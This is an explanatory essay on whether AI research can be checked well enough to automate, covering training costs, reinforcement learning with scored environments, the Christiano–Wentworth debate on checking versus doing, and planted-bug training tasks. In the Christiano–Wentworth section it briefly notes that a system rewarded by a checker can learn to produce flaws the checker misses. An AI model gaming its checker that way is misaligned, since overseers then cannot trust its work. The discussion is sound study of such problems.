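# Checking, outcome feedback and the automation of AI research

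## What is there to check when AI does AI research?

Automated AI research is the use of AI to do the scientific and engineering work that improves AI, such as collecting data, writing training code, running experiments and choosing which experiments to run. In 1964 I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, predicted that an "intelligence explosion" would follow once someone built a machine smarter than people. Some developers now plan for something close to this. OpenAI has announced a goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, as Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts.

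Training an AI system to do research well means telling it repeatedly which of its attempts were good. Once the system does work that the people training it could not have done, or far more work than they can read, they may no longer know which attempts were good. AI research could be an exception because so much of it ends in a number that a computer can produce. In 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, and they first discussed whether AI research is "verifiable enough" for AI to improve itself. The answer depends a good deal on what the work consists of and what its results look like at each stage.

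### How a language model learns

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In training, a program gives the model text, compares each prediction with the token that actually followed, and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. If the model gave the actual next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, which is about 0.69 for a probability of one half, about 4.6 for one in a hundred, and zero for certainty. The program averages this loss over many tokens, and nobody has to read or understand anything for it to do so.

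This long phase, pretraining, produces a model that can continue a text and do little else. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the later stages. The researchers trained the model in two shorter stages, first on selected documents and then on very long ones. Next, they had it imitate worked examples, trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finished with reinforcement learning.

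In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own attempts at a task rather than by copying answers. Each complete attempt is called a rollout, and a scoring rule gives it a number, called the reward. Training then makes the choices in high-scoring rollouts more likely. The task, its tools and its scoring rule together are called an environment. For example, an environment might contain a broken program, a terminal for editing it, and a set of tests that returns 1 if the repaired program passes and 0 if it fails. When a program does the scoring, as in this example, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

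Rollouts take a lot of time and compute even on mathematics problems. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) add up the energy that went into Olmo 3. They report that the reasoning models' rollouts averaged over 10,000 tokens, and that the processors that update the model stood idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for rollouts to finish. Research tasks make this worse because an attempt may include its own training run.

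### From an idea to a finished model

The chain begins with an idea, perhaps a different mix of training text or a change to the optimiser (the rule that turns prediction errors into parameter adjustments). A paragraph describing the idea takes little effort to write but contains nothing to measure, so people can only judge it by opinion, and they are often wrong. For example, adding scientific papers to the training text does not reliably make a better model and can make a small one worse, even though such papers look like ideal training text. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) reports this in an unusually frank account of how Hugging Face built SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. The eight researchers whom Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* spent relatively little time on high-level planning, though they thought it crucial to a project's productivity.

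Coding the idea gives quicker feedback than any other step. The program either crashes or runs, usually within minutes, and automatic tests catch many of the remaining mistakes. But they miss the kind of bug that lets the program run slightly wrong. Hugging Face's engineers had such a bug in the code that splits a model across processors.

Researchers next test the change on a small model. They train the model twice, once with the change and once without it, keep everything else the same, and compare the two loss curves and the scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They call this an ablation, and Hugging Face ran more than a hundred of them for SmolLM3. Small tests can be very cheap. The smallest training run in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project on Polish texts from before 1918, cost about $13.

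The outcome of an experiment can be hard to interpret. Small models score no better than chance on many questions about mathematics and code, so Ettinger and colleagues used a proxy, the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. Small gaps between scores may be noise. A model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on web pages because Wikipedia's next token is easier to guess, so a lower loss does not necessarily mean a more capable model.

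A larger test repeats the comparison at closer to the scale of the final training run. Hugging Face trained its full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens instead of the final 11 trillion. Testing at full size was impractical for the developers of Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, so they ran some of their tests on a 3-billion-parameter model. Tests of this kind take on the order of a thousand processor-hours or more. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) gives about 1,000 hours on Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and 2,200 for one about twice that size.

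Then somebody has to decide which changes go into the big run. This decision is a forecast, and no result tests it directly, because the developer trains the big model once, with all the chosen changes together, and never sees the models it might have trained instead. A reviewer can still check the tests behind the decision. Hugging Face's working rule is that a change that hurts a small model is safe to discard, while a change that helps one needs a longer test before anybody should trust it at full size.

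Engineers watch the training run for weeks, monitoring the loss continuously and looking for spikes, stalls and failing hardware. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring large runs as a matter of heuristics and on-the-fly interventions. In one drastic intervention, Hugging Face restarted its main run after a trillion tokens. The restart and related debugging used 46,080 GPU-hours.

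Judging the finished model is comparatively quick. For Olmo 3, one round of evaluating, merging and confirming candidate models took about 12 hours, after 36 hours of fine-tuning. But benchmarks test only what somebody thought to include, and they don't show why a model turned out as it did. Owen lists that kind of interpretation and high-level planning among the hardest tasks to automate.

| Training run | Model and data | Time | Approximate cost |
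|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model in *Wieszcz-XIX* | 47 million parameters | 18 hours on one rented card | $13 |
| Standard small test at Hugging Face | 1 billion parameters, 45 billion tokens | a day and a half on 8 H100s | $600 |
| Mid-size run in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1,000 H100-hours | $2,000 |
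| Main run of SmolLM3 at Hugging Face | 3 billion parameters, 11 trillion tokens | 30 days on 384 GPUs | $550,000 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, all final stages, by Ettinger and colleagues | 32 billion parameters, over 5.5 trillion tokens | 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s | $2.75 million |

(Every cost below the first row assumes $2 per GPU-hour, the price that Ettinger and colleagues use.)

None of these is a frontier model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million on its final training runs in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing of all kinds in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. At these prices, nobody can repeat a frontier training run thousands of times to collect rewards.

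But that $500 million was only about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development that year, and Denain and Wu found shares of 12% and 23% at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Morrison and colleagues measured processor-hours directly for Olmo 3 and found that 82% went to development. For SmolLM3 the figure was a little over a third, so the proportion varies with the project. Still, a developer gets many more results from smaller runs than the picture of one enormous run suggests. Spending figures don't show how much a developer can learn about the enormous run from the smaller ones.

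### Opinions, steps and results

Suppose an AI system proposes a new optimiser and submits its code, experiments and a write-up. A developer who wants to train the system on this work can get a signal in three ways.

A person can read the write-up and say how good it seems. Developers already train models on many such opinions, which they collect by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The quality of these opinions depends on the reader's competence, and a system trained on them may learn to write persuasively about mediocre optimisers.

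A reviewer can instead go through the work step by step, checking whether the system tuned the old optimiser as carefully as the new one, whether it changed one thing at a time, and whether the conclusion follows from the experiments. This is process-based feedback, which gives credit for sound steps whatever the final number is. It can expose a lucky result, but it needs a reviewer who can follow every step, which is hard if the system is better at research than the reviewer.

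The remaining option, outcome-based feedback, does not assess the argument. A program trains one model with the new optimiser and another with the old, and the reward is the difference in loss. The reward would be the same even if no person understood the mathematics behind the optimiser. People still have to choose what to measure, and the Wikipedia case shows how a sensible-looking measure can diverge from what they wanted.

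Using an AI system as the judge still falls under one of the three options. Toner and colleagues report that developers do this on a massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions. A model's rating of a write-up is still an opinion, and its audit of the steps is still a judgment of those steps. The verdict is cheaper than a person's, but it is not a measurement.

A measured result is most useful for training when it is objective, fast, easy to obtain in bulk, low in noise and graded instead of all-or-nothing. Code and small tests come fairly close to providing such results, but ideas and choices about what goes into the big run do not, at least when judged alone. If a rollout were long enough to include both an idea and its test, the final loss would measure the two together.

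Toner and colleagues sort research tasks into four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, conducting experiments, having ideas, and strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of benchmarks for the lower two levels and none for the upper two. People who expect automation to stall argue that the tasks AI has taken over so far are unusually easy to specify and assess, so quick progress on them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner. People who expect explosive progress reply that automating the easy tasks speeds up work on the hard ones. The workshop's participants could not agree on what evidence would decide between these views in advance.

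### Four milestones

Arguments about automated research often go wrong because the participants have different achievements in mind. The most modest is AI that speeds researchers up, while people still choose the problems and remain responsible for the results. Toner and colleagues count any such use as automation, and by that standard automation was already well under way at the leading companies at the time of the July 2025 workshop.

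Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, defines parity as the point at which a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers, if the humans had no AI developed after 2020. Parity concerns total output, so the AI systems can be worse than people at some things and make up for it in numbers, speed and breadth of knowledge. The essay expects AI to reach parity in this way, while still needing far more data than a person to learn a new skill. Human researchers would therefore still be well worth employing. The essay's guess is that the AI systems and humans together might achieve ten times as much as the humans alone.

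Full automation is a stricter standard, because no task can still need a person. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes systems that could replace any remote research worker at the leading companies. It treats full automation as the trigger for a software intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates because AI improves AI software on a fixed stock of hardware. The 2026 essay places the start of the explosion earlier, at parity, and predicts that human experts will become obsolete only fairly deep into it. Forethought alone has therefore used "automating AI research" for two different points, so a forecast date for it is of little use unless readers know which point is meant.

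Research ability well above that of the best people goes beyond these. Full automation does not imply it, since AI systems could do every research task without producing any single piece of work that a good human researcher couldn't.

The need for checking changes as more of AI research is automated. A researcher who uses AI to write code faster can check the code by running it. Parity might require only much more of the work that people already know how to judge. Full automation includes choosing what goes into a frontier training run, and human judgement about that choice is itself a forecast that developers can rarely test. Research far above human level may include work whose reasoning no reviewer could follow, even if its results were easy to measure. Which of these milestones require training on work that people cannot check?

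## Is research easier to check than to do?

Nearly anyone can check a finished Sudoku grid, including people who could never have solved it. If research were like that, human researchers could keep grading AI systems' work well after the systems had become better at research than they are. The verification-generation gap is the difference between how hard it is to produce a good piece of work and how hard it is to check one. Disagreements about automated research are often about how large this gap is, and whether a large gap is enough for humans to keep grading systems that are better than they are.

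### Puzzles with quick checks

Computer science has a precise version of the Sudoku case. The problem is to determine whether any selection from a list of 50 whole numbers, some positive and some negative, adds up to zero. There are 2⁵⁰ possible selections, a little over a quadrillion, so trying them all takes a very long time. But checking a proposed selection takes at most 49 additions. Ten more numbers on the list would multiply the possible selections by about a thousand but add only ten additions to the longest check.

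Quanta Magazine's *A Short Guide to Hard Problems* (2018) introduces complexity theory, which sorts problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Computer scientists have long believed that NP is larger than P, which would mean that some problems are much harder to solve than to check.

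Sometimes the solver can also supply evidence that makes checking easier. Proving that a large number is prime takes a lot of computation, but *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) describes certificates that let anyone confirm the result quickly. Negative claims, such as "this code has no bugs", are harder to support. One example proves that a solution exists, but someone who says there is none has to show that they looked hard enough.

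John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks people draw the wrong lesson from NP. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, so it is not evidence that other problems are easy to check. As a counterexample, he notes that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Many real questions are also not computational problems. For example, Wentworth has no idea how to write down a test for which fridge best serves his own long-term values. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) compares the certificate in an NP problem to missing context that would settle a task's answer, but cautions that this is not a formal equivalence.

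Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, responded to the stopping example by arguing that, in practice, someone who asks for a program that stops can send back any program whose behaviour is unclear and ask for one that obviously stops. That seems right for most delegated work. It is less reassuring in research, where the merits of the best available idea may not be obvious.

### Christiano's claim and Wentworth's reply

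Christiano thinks checking is far easier than doing in almost every field of research and development. He says a mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with it. He also argues that confirming that general relativity explains the known phenomena is much easier than inventing the theory, and that a buyer who can run experiments on a quantum computer can tell whether it works without knowing how to build one. He concedes that the evidence is less objective in fields such as philosophy, but expects the same pattern there. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike made a similar claim about academic research but acknowledged exceptions such as cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption.

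Wentworth replies that people often fail to notice bad work. He expects that if he researched a random object in his house in depth, he would usually find that it was making his life worse in some way he had missed. A badly placed screen gives its owner a sore neck hours later, and the owner may never connect the two. Since buyers don't notice such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He thinks expertise is also hard to judge, because much of it is knowing which questions to ask, and outsiders who don't know what to ask can't check the answers.

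Wentworth and Christiano also disagreed about peer review. Wentworth argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to find every mistake. If the penalty for missing one were death, he said, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that nobody would be competent to write papers on those terms either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. He added that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. He had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly when shown them. Wentworth objected that people rarely hear about flaws that are hard to confirm, so a shortage of examples proves little.

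Christiano and Wentworth are to some extent answering different questions. Christiano compares the difficulty of checking with that of doing, while Wentworth's household goods mostly show that checking can be hard in absolute terms. The owner of the badly placed screen still couldn't have built a better one. Both men could be right, and a manager who only wants useful work from a contractor can tolerate the difficulty of checking. That difficulty matters more in training, because a system rewarded by a checker can learn to produce the flaws that the checker misses.

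### Machine learning papers

Machine learning is one of Christiano's examples. He thinks good papers are easier to recognise than to write, but that recognising them takes more data than a paper usually contains. He suggests a reader might get this data by inspecting the code or from independent replications.

Suppose a paper reports that a new optimiser lowers the loss of a model with 1 billion parameters. Anyone with the code can check that by running the old and new optimisers once each, which costs about $1,200 at $600 for a standard small test. A careful reader would also have to think of asking whether the researchers tuned the old optimiser as thoroughly as the new one. Running both at five different step sizes would bring the total to $6,000, which is still little compared with the cost of months of a researcher's time. Testing whether the advantage holds in a much larger model costs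 more, and it may take years to find out whether the idea changes the field.

So Christiano's view fits the reported number well, as Wentworth's does the things a reader has to know to look for. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper on delegating research to AI agents, supports Wentworth's view of experimental code. It argues that finding subtle bugs, such as test data leaking into the training data, takes the same expertise as building the experiment, and that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it. Even mathematicians, who can check every line of an argument, accepted Alfred Kempe's faulty proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years.

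A good research idea is harder to produce than to check. An idea takes only a sentence to state and a training run to test, but the work of producing one isn't finished until the idea is good. If one idea in twenty improves the model, and nobody can tell which without a test, a researcher will need twenty tests on average to produce a good idea, while checking somebody else's takes one. The gap is then about twenty to one, however much compute each test takes. For a researcher with better judgement, whose ideas work one time in five, it would be about five to one.

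A ratio of twenty to one is little help if one test costs $100 million and nobody can afford it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the cost of human checking directly, based on how long feedback takes, how experienced the checker is and what the checker's time is worth. Experts check faster, but if their pay rises faster than their speed, each check costs more.

### Verifier's law

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025) connects checking to training. The AI researcher's "law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. By "verifiable" he means that a task has five properties:

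- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- **Speed:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- **Scalability:** many solutions can go through the check at once.
- **Low noise:** the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
- **Graded reward:** the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

The reasoning behind the list is that a neural network learns most when it gets many updates that each carry a lot of information. A slow check means fewer updates, and a noisy one makes each less informative. Wei notes that most benchmarks lack the last property because they mark each answer pass or fail, but that averaging the results over many examples still gives a graded score. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued much the same, and expects tasks that nobody can verify to depend on generalisation from other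 training or on weaker methods such as imitation.

Wei's evidence is that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has since solved most of them. This supports the prediction about easy checks, but it is much weaker support for proportionality. As Wei himself says, tasks without the first four properties would have difficulty becoming popular benchmarks. That leaves hardly any record of how fast AI has improved at those tasks. "Proportional" is best read as a rule of thumb, since nobody has measured either quantity on a scale that would make it literally true.

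How easy a task is to check depends partly on preparation. Checking an answer to a competition mathematics problem takes a lot of work without the answer key but almost none with it, and a good set of test cases makes code similarly easy to check. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) sets a demanding standard for this preparation, requiring task descriptions so complete that two experts writing checkers independently would accept the same solutions. This standard excludes tasks like making a game "more fun". Someone has to do this work once for each task, after which a computer can check any number of attempts.

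### Expensive to check, or no known way to check

"Hard to verify" covers several different problems, and a remedy for one may not help with another. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (Yang, 2026) divides tasks into those that are subjective, those that take little effort to check and those that take a lot. Some tasks that take a lot of effort to check still have definite answers. Toner's *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* gives the example of a proposed chemical reaction, which either makes the substance or doesn't, but has to be tested in a laboratory. A task can also be easy to check without having a single right answer, such as writing a poem that must satisfy fixed constraints.

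Other checks are slow. A strategy memo may be impossible to grade today but fairly easy to grade in six months, once its predictions have come true or failed. Spending more money can't shorten the wait, but a developer can keep the memo and score it later.

Checking is harder when nobody knows what check to run. *Benchmarking Real Work* calls a task fuzzy when it is hard to evaluate, and separates tasks whose goal is unclear from tasks with a clear goal that is hard to confirm. More computing power might help with the second kind, but it doesn't settle what "a promising research direction" means. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, find fuzzy tasks throughout alignment research, and part of their definition is that people may be confidently wrong about them. Other checks are too dangerous to run, such as testing an alignment method by building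 a superintelligence. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* calls this category "unsafe to verify".

A developer can deal with a slow or expensive check by spending more, waiting longer or finding an easier substitute, but when no check is known, somebody first has to invent one. AI will therefore probably take over tasks with slow or expensive checks much sooner than tasks with no known check.

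Most of the steps from idea to finished model are expensive to check. The ratings below are rough judgements based on the costs and difficulties that Hugging Face, Ettinger and colleagues, and others reported for those steps.

| Research task | Objective? | Fast? | Scalable? | Low noise? | Graded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing an idea, judged on paper | No | Yes | Yes, with AI judges | No | Yes, as a rating |
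| Writing code, judged by tests | Yes | Yes, usually minutes | Yes | Mostly, but tests miss subtle bugs | Partly, by share of tests passed |
| Improving a small model | Yes, for loss | No, about a day | Yes, at about $600 a run | Partly, since small gaps may be chance | Yes |
| Improving a mid-size model | Yes, for loss | No, often days | Only with a large budget | Better than for a small model | Yes |
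| Choosing changes for the big run | In principle | No, weeks or more | No | No, one result covers all the changes | Yes, for the whole bundle |
| Stepping in during the big run | Partly | Spikes show at once, lasting effects don't | No | No | Partly |
| Picking the best finished model | Only for what benchmarks cover | No, about half a day | Yes, at moderate cost | Partly | Yes |

Taken literally, Wei's "few seconds" would exclude every check here except some code tests and opinions about ideas. A small training test takes tens of thousands of times longer. But speed and cost are matters of degree, and a large developer can afford many slow checks. Ten thousand small tests at $600 each would cost $6 million, a little over 1% of what Denain and Wu estimate OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024. Spending on that scale would not make it easy to check the choice of what goes into the big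 run.

A good rating for code also calls for some caution. *LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) lists whether code passes a specific test as easy to verify, and whether an academic paper is high quality as hard to verify. Code quality is harder to verify than a test result, and in that respect it is more like the quality of a paper. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that many code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, were not good enough for the projects to accept.

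### When every attempt fails

The ratings could also change as models improve. In August 2026 a researcher at MATS, an AI safety training programme, reported giving 12 models, ranging from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, three attempts each at the same research task. The task, described in *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, was to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei.

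The 2018 experiment tested whether debate could help a weak judge. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from only six visible pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six and picked a winner. The debaters chose their pixels by searching through possible continuations of the game, much as a chess program does. A reproduction needs both a trained judge and a working game, and the researcher broke the work down into 14 requirements.

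GPT-3 went wrong early in the part that trains the judge. GPT-3.5 defined the digit classifier correctly but failed on the conceptual parts, for example by letting the debaters play at random. GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders where the hardest code should have gone. The first model to write a genuine search and debate was o1, in one of its three attempts. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote programs that looked mostly right but contained subtle errors. In one, a missing minus sign on the liar's turns made the two debaters cooperate instead of compete. Most attempts from GPT-5 onwards substantially reproduced the experiment, including all three by GPT-5.6.

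Models met more of the requirements from GPT-3.5 onwards, but scoring each attempt only as a success or failure shows almost no progress until a sudden jump at GPT-5. The researcher also concludes that in 2023 the task would have looked uncheckable, and so unsuitable for training with verifiable rewards, because the attempts were all so bad that a check could have found little difference between them. Once models began to produce partial solutions, the same 14 requirements could separate better attempts from worse ones.

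The missing minus sign is also relevant to the older dispute. The program looked fine, so a reader who didn't know what to look for could easily have accepted it, as Wentworth would predict. But once somebody has pointed to the line, anyone who understands the game can confirm the mistake in a minute, as Christiano would predict.

Repeated failures can also mean that the check is broken. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examines tasks submitted for a benchmark of command-line work, including 125 that no model had passed legitimately. Of these, 78 had a working reference solution and passed the validity checks. The other 47 needed repair or exclusion, or remained unresolved. Although a program scored every task, more than a third of those that seemed hardest were therefore doubtful as tests of ability.

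The debate reproduction is also a single task with one author's checklist, and three attempts per model is a small sample. Later models may have seen more discussion of the 2018 paper in their training text. Most importantly, the researcher could write 14 requirements because the experiment already existed and its correct form was known. Nobody has such a list for a new research problem. Checking whether a method lowers loss on held-out text doesn't require one, so an AI system could in principle get credit for a method that nobody had thought to specify.

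## How can measured results train a model beyond what people can judge?

Greenblatt's case for automated AI research depends on giving models this kind of credit over and over again. He made it to Patel in August 2026, in a conversation with plenty of digressions. As a set of premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. Developers can package many small pieces of AI research as environments, each with a modest amount of computing power and a program that scores the result.
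2. They can make these environments in bulk and train a model on them with reinforcement learning.
3. A model trained this way keeps getting better at the tasks, even after it has passed the people who set them.
4. The skill carries over to the research that developers care about most, including decisions about training runs too large to practise on.

If all four premises are true, AI can become better than people at AI research without anyone judging its reasoning. Patel imagined a GPT-7.5 that trains on a hundred such environments and becomes GPT-8, a much better researcher, which then helps to build GPT-9. The first two premises depend mostly on engineering and money, and there is already good evidence for both. Later sections test premise 3 against training results, and premise 4 against what researchers know about large runs and transfer. Greenblatt said he was claiming premise 4 only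 "implicitly", but the conclusion depends on it more than on any of the others.

### Small research tasks

Greenblatt's first example is an environment in which a model has eight H100s and tries to improve the training of another model about the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, already has nearly this form. Competitors train a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on eight H100s and try to reach a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* traces the time from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes in January 2025 and 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. By May 2026 the record was 81.2 seconds, according to *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), an account of a class project at Yale.

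Other tasks could include training image classifiers or video generators, or doing short fine-tuning runs on a much larger model. Some could test whether a model can carry out an idea somebody else chose. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) contains 19 tasks like this, based on successive speedrun records. An AI agent gets the previous record's training script, sometimes with hints, and tries to reproduce the next improvement. Patel suggested a more open task, in which the model can use any method to build a system that gets better at a video game the more it plays.

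Writing thousands of these tasks by hand would be slow, but AI can do much of the work. Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, had GPT-5 propose 1,000 research topics and turn them into tasks. Each task has a description, a dataset if it needs one, starter code and an evaluation program that returns a single number. GPT-5 also tried to run each task and repaired or rewrote the ones that failed. This left 555 tasks that ran and returned a number, but no human checked them, so some may not measure anything useful. GPT-5 then attempted each task up to 256 times. It reliably beat the starter code on 175 tasks, sometimes beat it on 185, and never beat it on the other 195.

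The tasks also have to run quickly, so the pipeline in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) shrinks each dataset to 50–200 examples. A model can probably learn from tasks with so little data how to get a training program working, but not much about what makes a large model good.

### Eight attempts at one task

Suppose a developer has the environments. A common way to train on them is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model attempts the same task several times. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ. A program scores each one, and the training code compares each score with the average for the group. *DAPO* (2025), a report on an open reinforcement learning system, gives the formula for what researchers call the advantage of attempt i:

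Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the attempt's score, and mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores in the group. The group mean is a baseline, an estimate of the model's expected score on this task. Older methods trained a second network to make that estimate. Dividing by the standard deviation puts different tasks on a similar scale, so a task scored in seconds doesn't outweigh one scored in percentage points.

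The advantage then sets the weight of each attempt in the update. Leaving out some corrections, the training code adjusts the model's parameters to reduce

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ Aᵢ ln pᵢₜ

where pᵢₜ is the probability that the model gives to token t of attempt i, and N is the number of tokens in the whole group. This is the pretraining loss again, applied to text the model wrote itself and multiplied by the advantage. When the advantage is positive, reducing L makes the attempt's tokens more likely. When it is negative, reducing L makes them less likely. The corrections mainly allow for the model having changed since it made the attempts, and stop a single update from changing it too much.

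Suppose a recipe trains a GPT-2-sized model to a target loss in 180 seconds, and the task is to make it faster. An attempt scores one point for every second it saves. It scores zero if it saves no time, crashes or misses the target loss. The times below are invented.

| Attempt | Change to the recipe | Training time | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An unfamiliar rescaling step in the optimiser | 150 s | 30 | +20 | +2.0 |
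| 2 | Lower-precision arithmetic | 162 s | 18 | +8 | +0.8 |
| 3 | Larger parameter updates early on | 166 s | 14 | +4 | +0.4 |
| 4 | Fewer training steps | 168 s | 12 | +2 | +0.2 |
| 5 | Smaller starting values for the parameters | 174 s | 6 | −4 | −0.4 |
| 6 | More text in each training step | 187 s | 0 | −10 | −1.0 |
| 7 | A new way of loading the data | crashed | 0 | −10 | −1.0 |
| 8 | One layer removed | missed the target loss | 0 | −10 | −1.0 |

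The scores add up to 80, so the mean is 10, and the standard deviation is also 10. The update makes the first four attempts more likely, attempt 1 most of all. It makes attempt 5 less likely, even though that attempt improved the recipe, because the model usually saves more than six seconds.

To see the size of the change, suppose each attempt had been a single choice among eight equally likely options. One update with a step size of 1 would raise the probability of attempt 1's option from 12.5% to about 15.9% and lower the probability of each of the three failures' options to about 10.9%. Real attempts contain thousands of choices, and this method doesn't identify which of them mattered. *FIPO* (2026) points out that GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, whatever it contributed. If attempt 1 included an hour of pointless debugging, the update reinforces the debugging too.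 The hope is that over many groups, pointless steps appear about equally often in good and bad attempts, so their effects mostly cancel out.

Developers already use this approach on a large scale for other kinds of work. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology company Xiaomi, describes updates that each used 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 attempts in total. The tasks covered coding, office work, visual design and cybersecurity. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of its two models. Running the attempts and updating the model each accounted for a little under half of that, and grading accounted for the rest.

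These figures give a rough idea of what it would cost to use research tasks instead. If each of the 25,000 attempts included one three-minute training run on eight H100s, the runs would add about $20,000 to every update at $2 per GPU-hour. Over a hundred updates, that would add $2 million, which a large developer could easily afford. But if each attempt used Hugging Face's standard $600 test instead, the tests for a single update would cost $15 million. A developer could use far fewer attempts per update, but the signal would be noisier.

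### Nobody has to know why it worked

Nobody in the worked example has to understand the rescaling step, because the update uses only the measured time of 150 seconds. The person who wrote the environment may never have heard of the step, and the model's own explanation of why it helps could be wrong. Training can therefore continue past the level of the people running it. The baseline also rises as the model improves. Once the model saves 30 seconds on a typical attempt, the same rescaling step has an advantage of about zero, and training reinforces only faster attempts.

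Cai and colleagues trained smaller models to imitate GPT-5's better attempts. This gives the smaller models a standard to reach but doesn't directly reward them for exceeding it. GRPO instead uses the model's own attempts, so it has nothing to reinforce if the model never produces a better one.

The rescaling step may be useless outside this task. It might help a model with 124 million parameters but not one a thousand times larger. In Patel's summary of the plan, the developer discards what the model found on the small tasks and keeps the improved research taste. Results on a single task can't distinguish a good habit, such as tuning the old method properly before judging a new one, from a memorised trick. Across thousands of different tasks, the habit should help much more often than any one trick, so the argument depends on having many environments.

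Anything the score leaves out also has no effect on the update. Attempt 1's advantage would still be +2.0 if it had made the model worse at long documents, or if it had simply drawn a lucky set of random starting values. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a version of the contest in which competitors may change only the optimiser and a few related settings, and a result must clear a statistical threshold to count, which guards against luck. An environment can include the same threshold rule, but each attempt then needs several training runs instead of one.

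### Bugs planted on purpose

Patel mentioned rumours that subtle bugs had ruined some very large training runs, and wondered whether AI would get good at finding them. Greenblatt thought this would be one of the easier research skills to train. A developer could plant a subtle bug in a training recipe, ask the model to find it, and check the answer against the planted bug. He said he wouldn't be surprised if companies were already doing this.

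In November 2026, researchers at Google and two American universities published a system of this kind, *BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026). They made 6,674 broken versions of 222 working machine learning projects. An AI agent reads a project and damages it, perhaps in how it loads the data or trains the model. The damage counts only if the program crashes or its result clearly worsens. Where the normal variation between runs is known, the result has to drop by more than three standard deviations. To separate real bugs from harmless changes, the system then undoes the edits until the original result returns, and applies each edit on its own to the clean project. The model in training gets the broken project without any hint of what is wrong.

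A bug is much easier to plant than to find, so the agent that plants it doesn't have to be better than the model that looks for it. Wu and colleagues tested 14 models on a benchmark of projects with planted bugs. The best model fully repaired 95% of the projects with one bug, but only 9% of larger projects with 23 to 60 bugs. Developers can therefore make tasks that no current model can reliably solve and still know the answers. This supports premises 1 and 2 quite strongly, at least for debugging.

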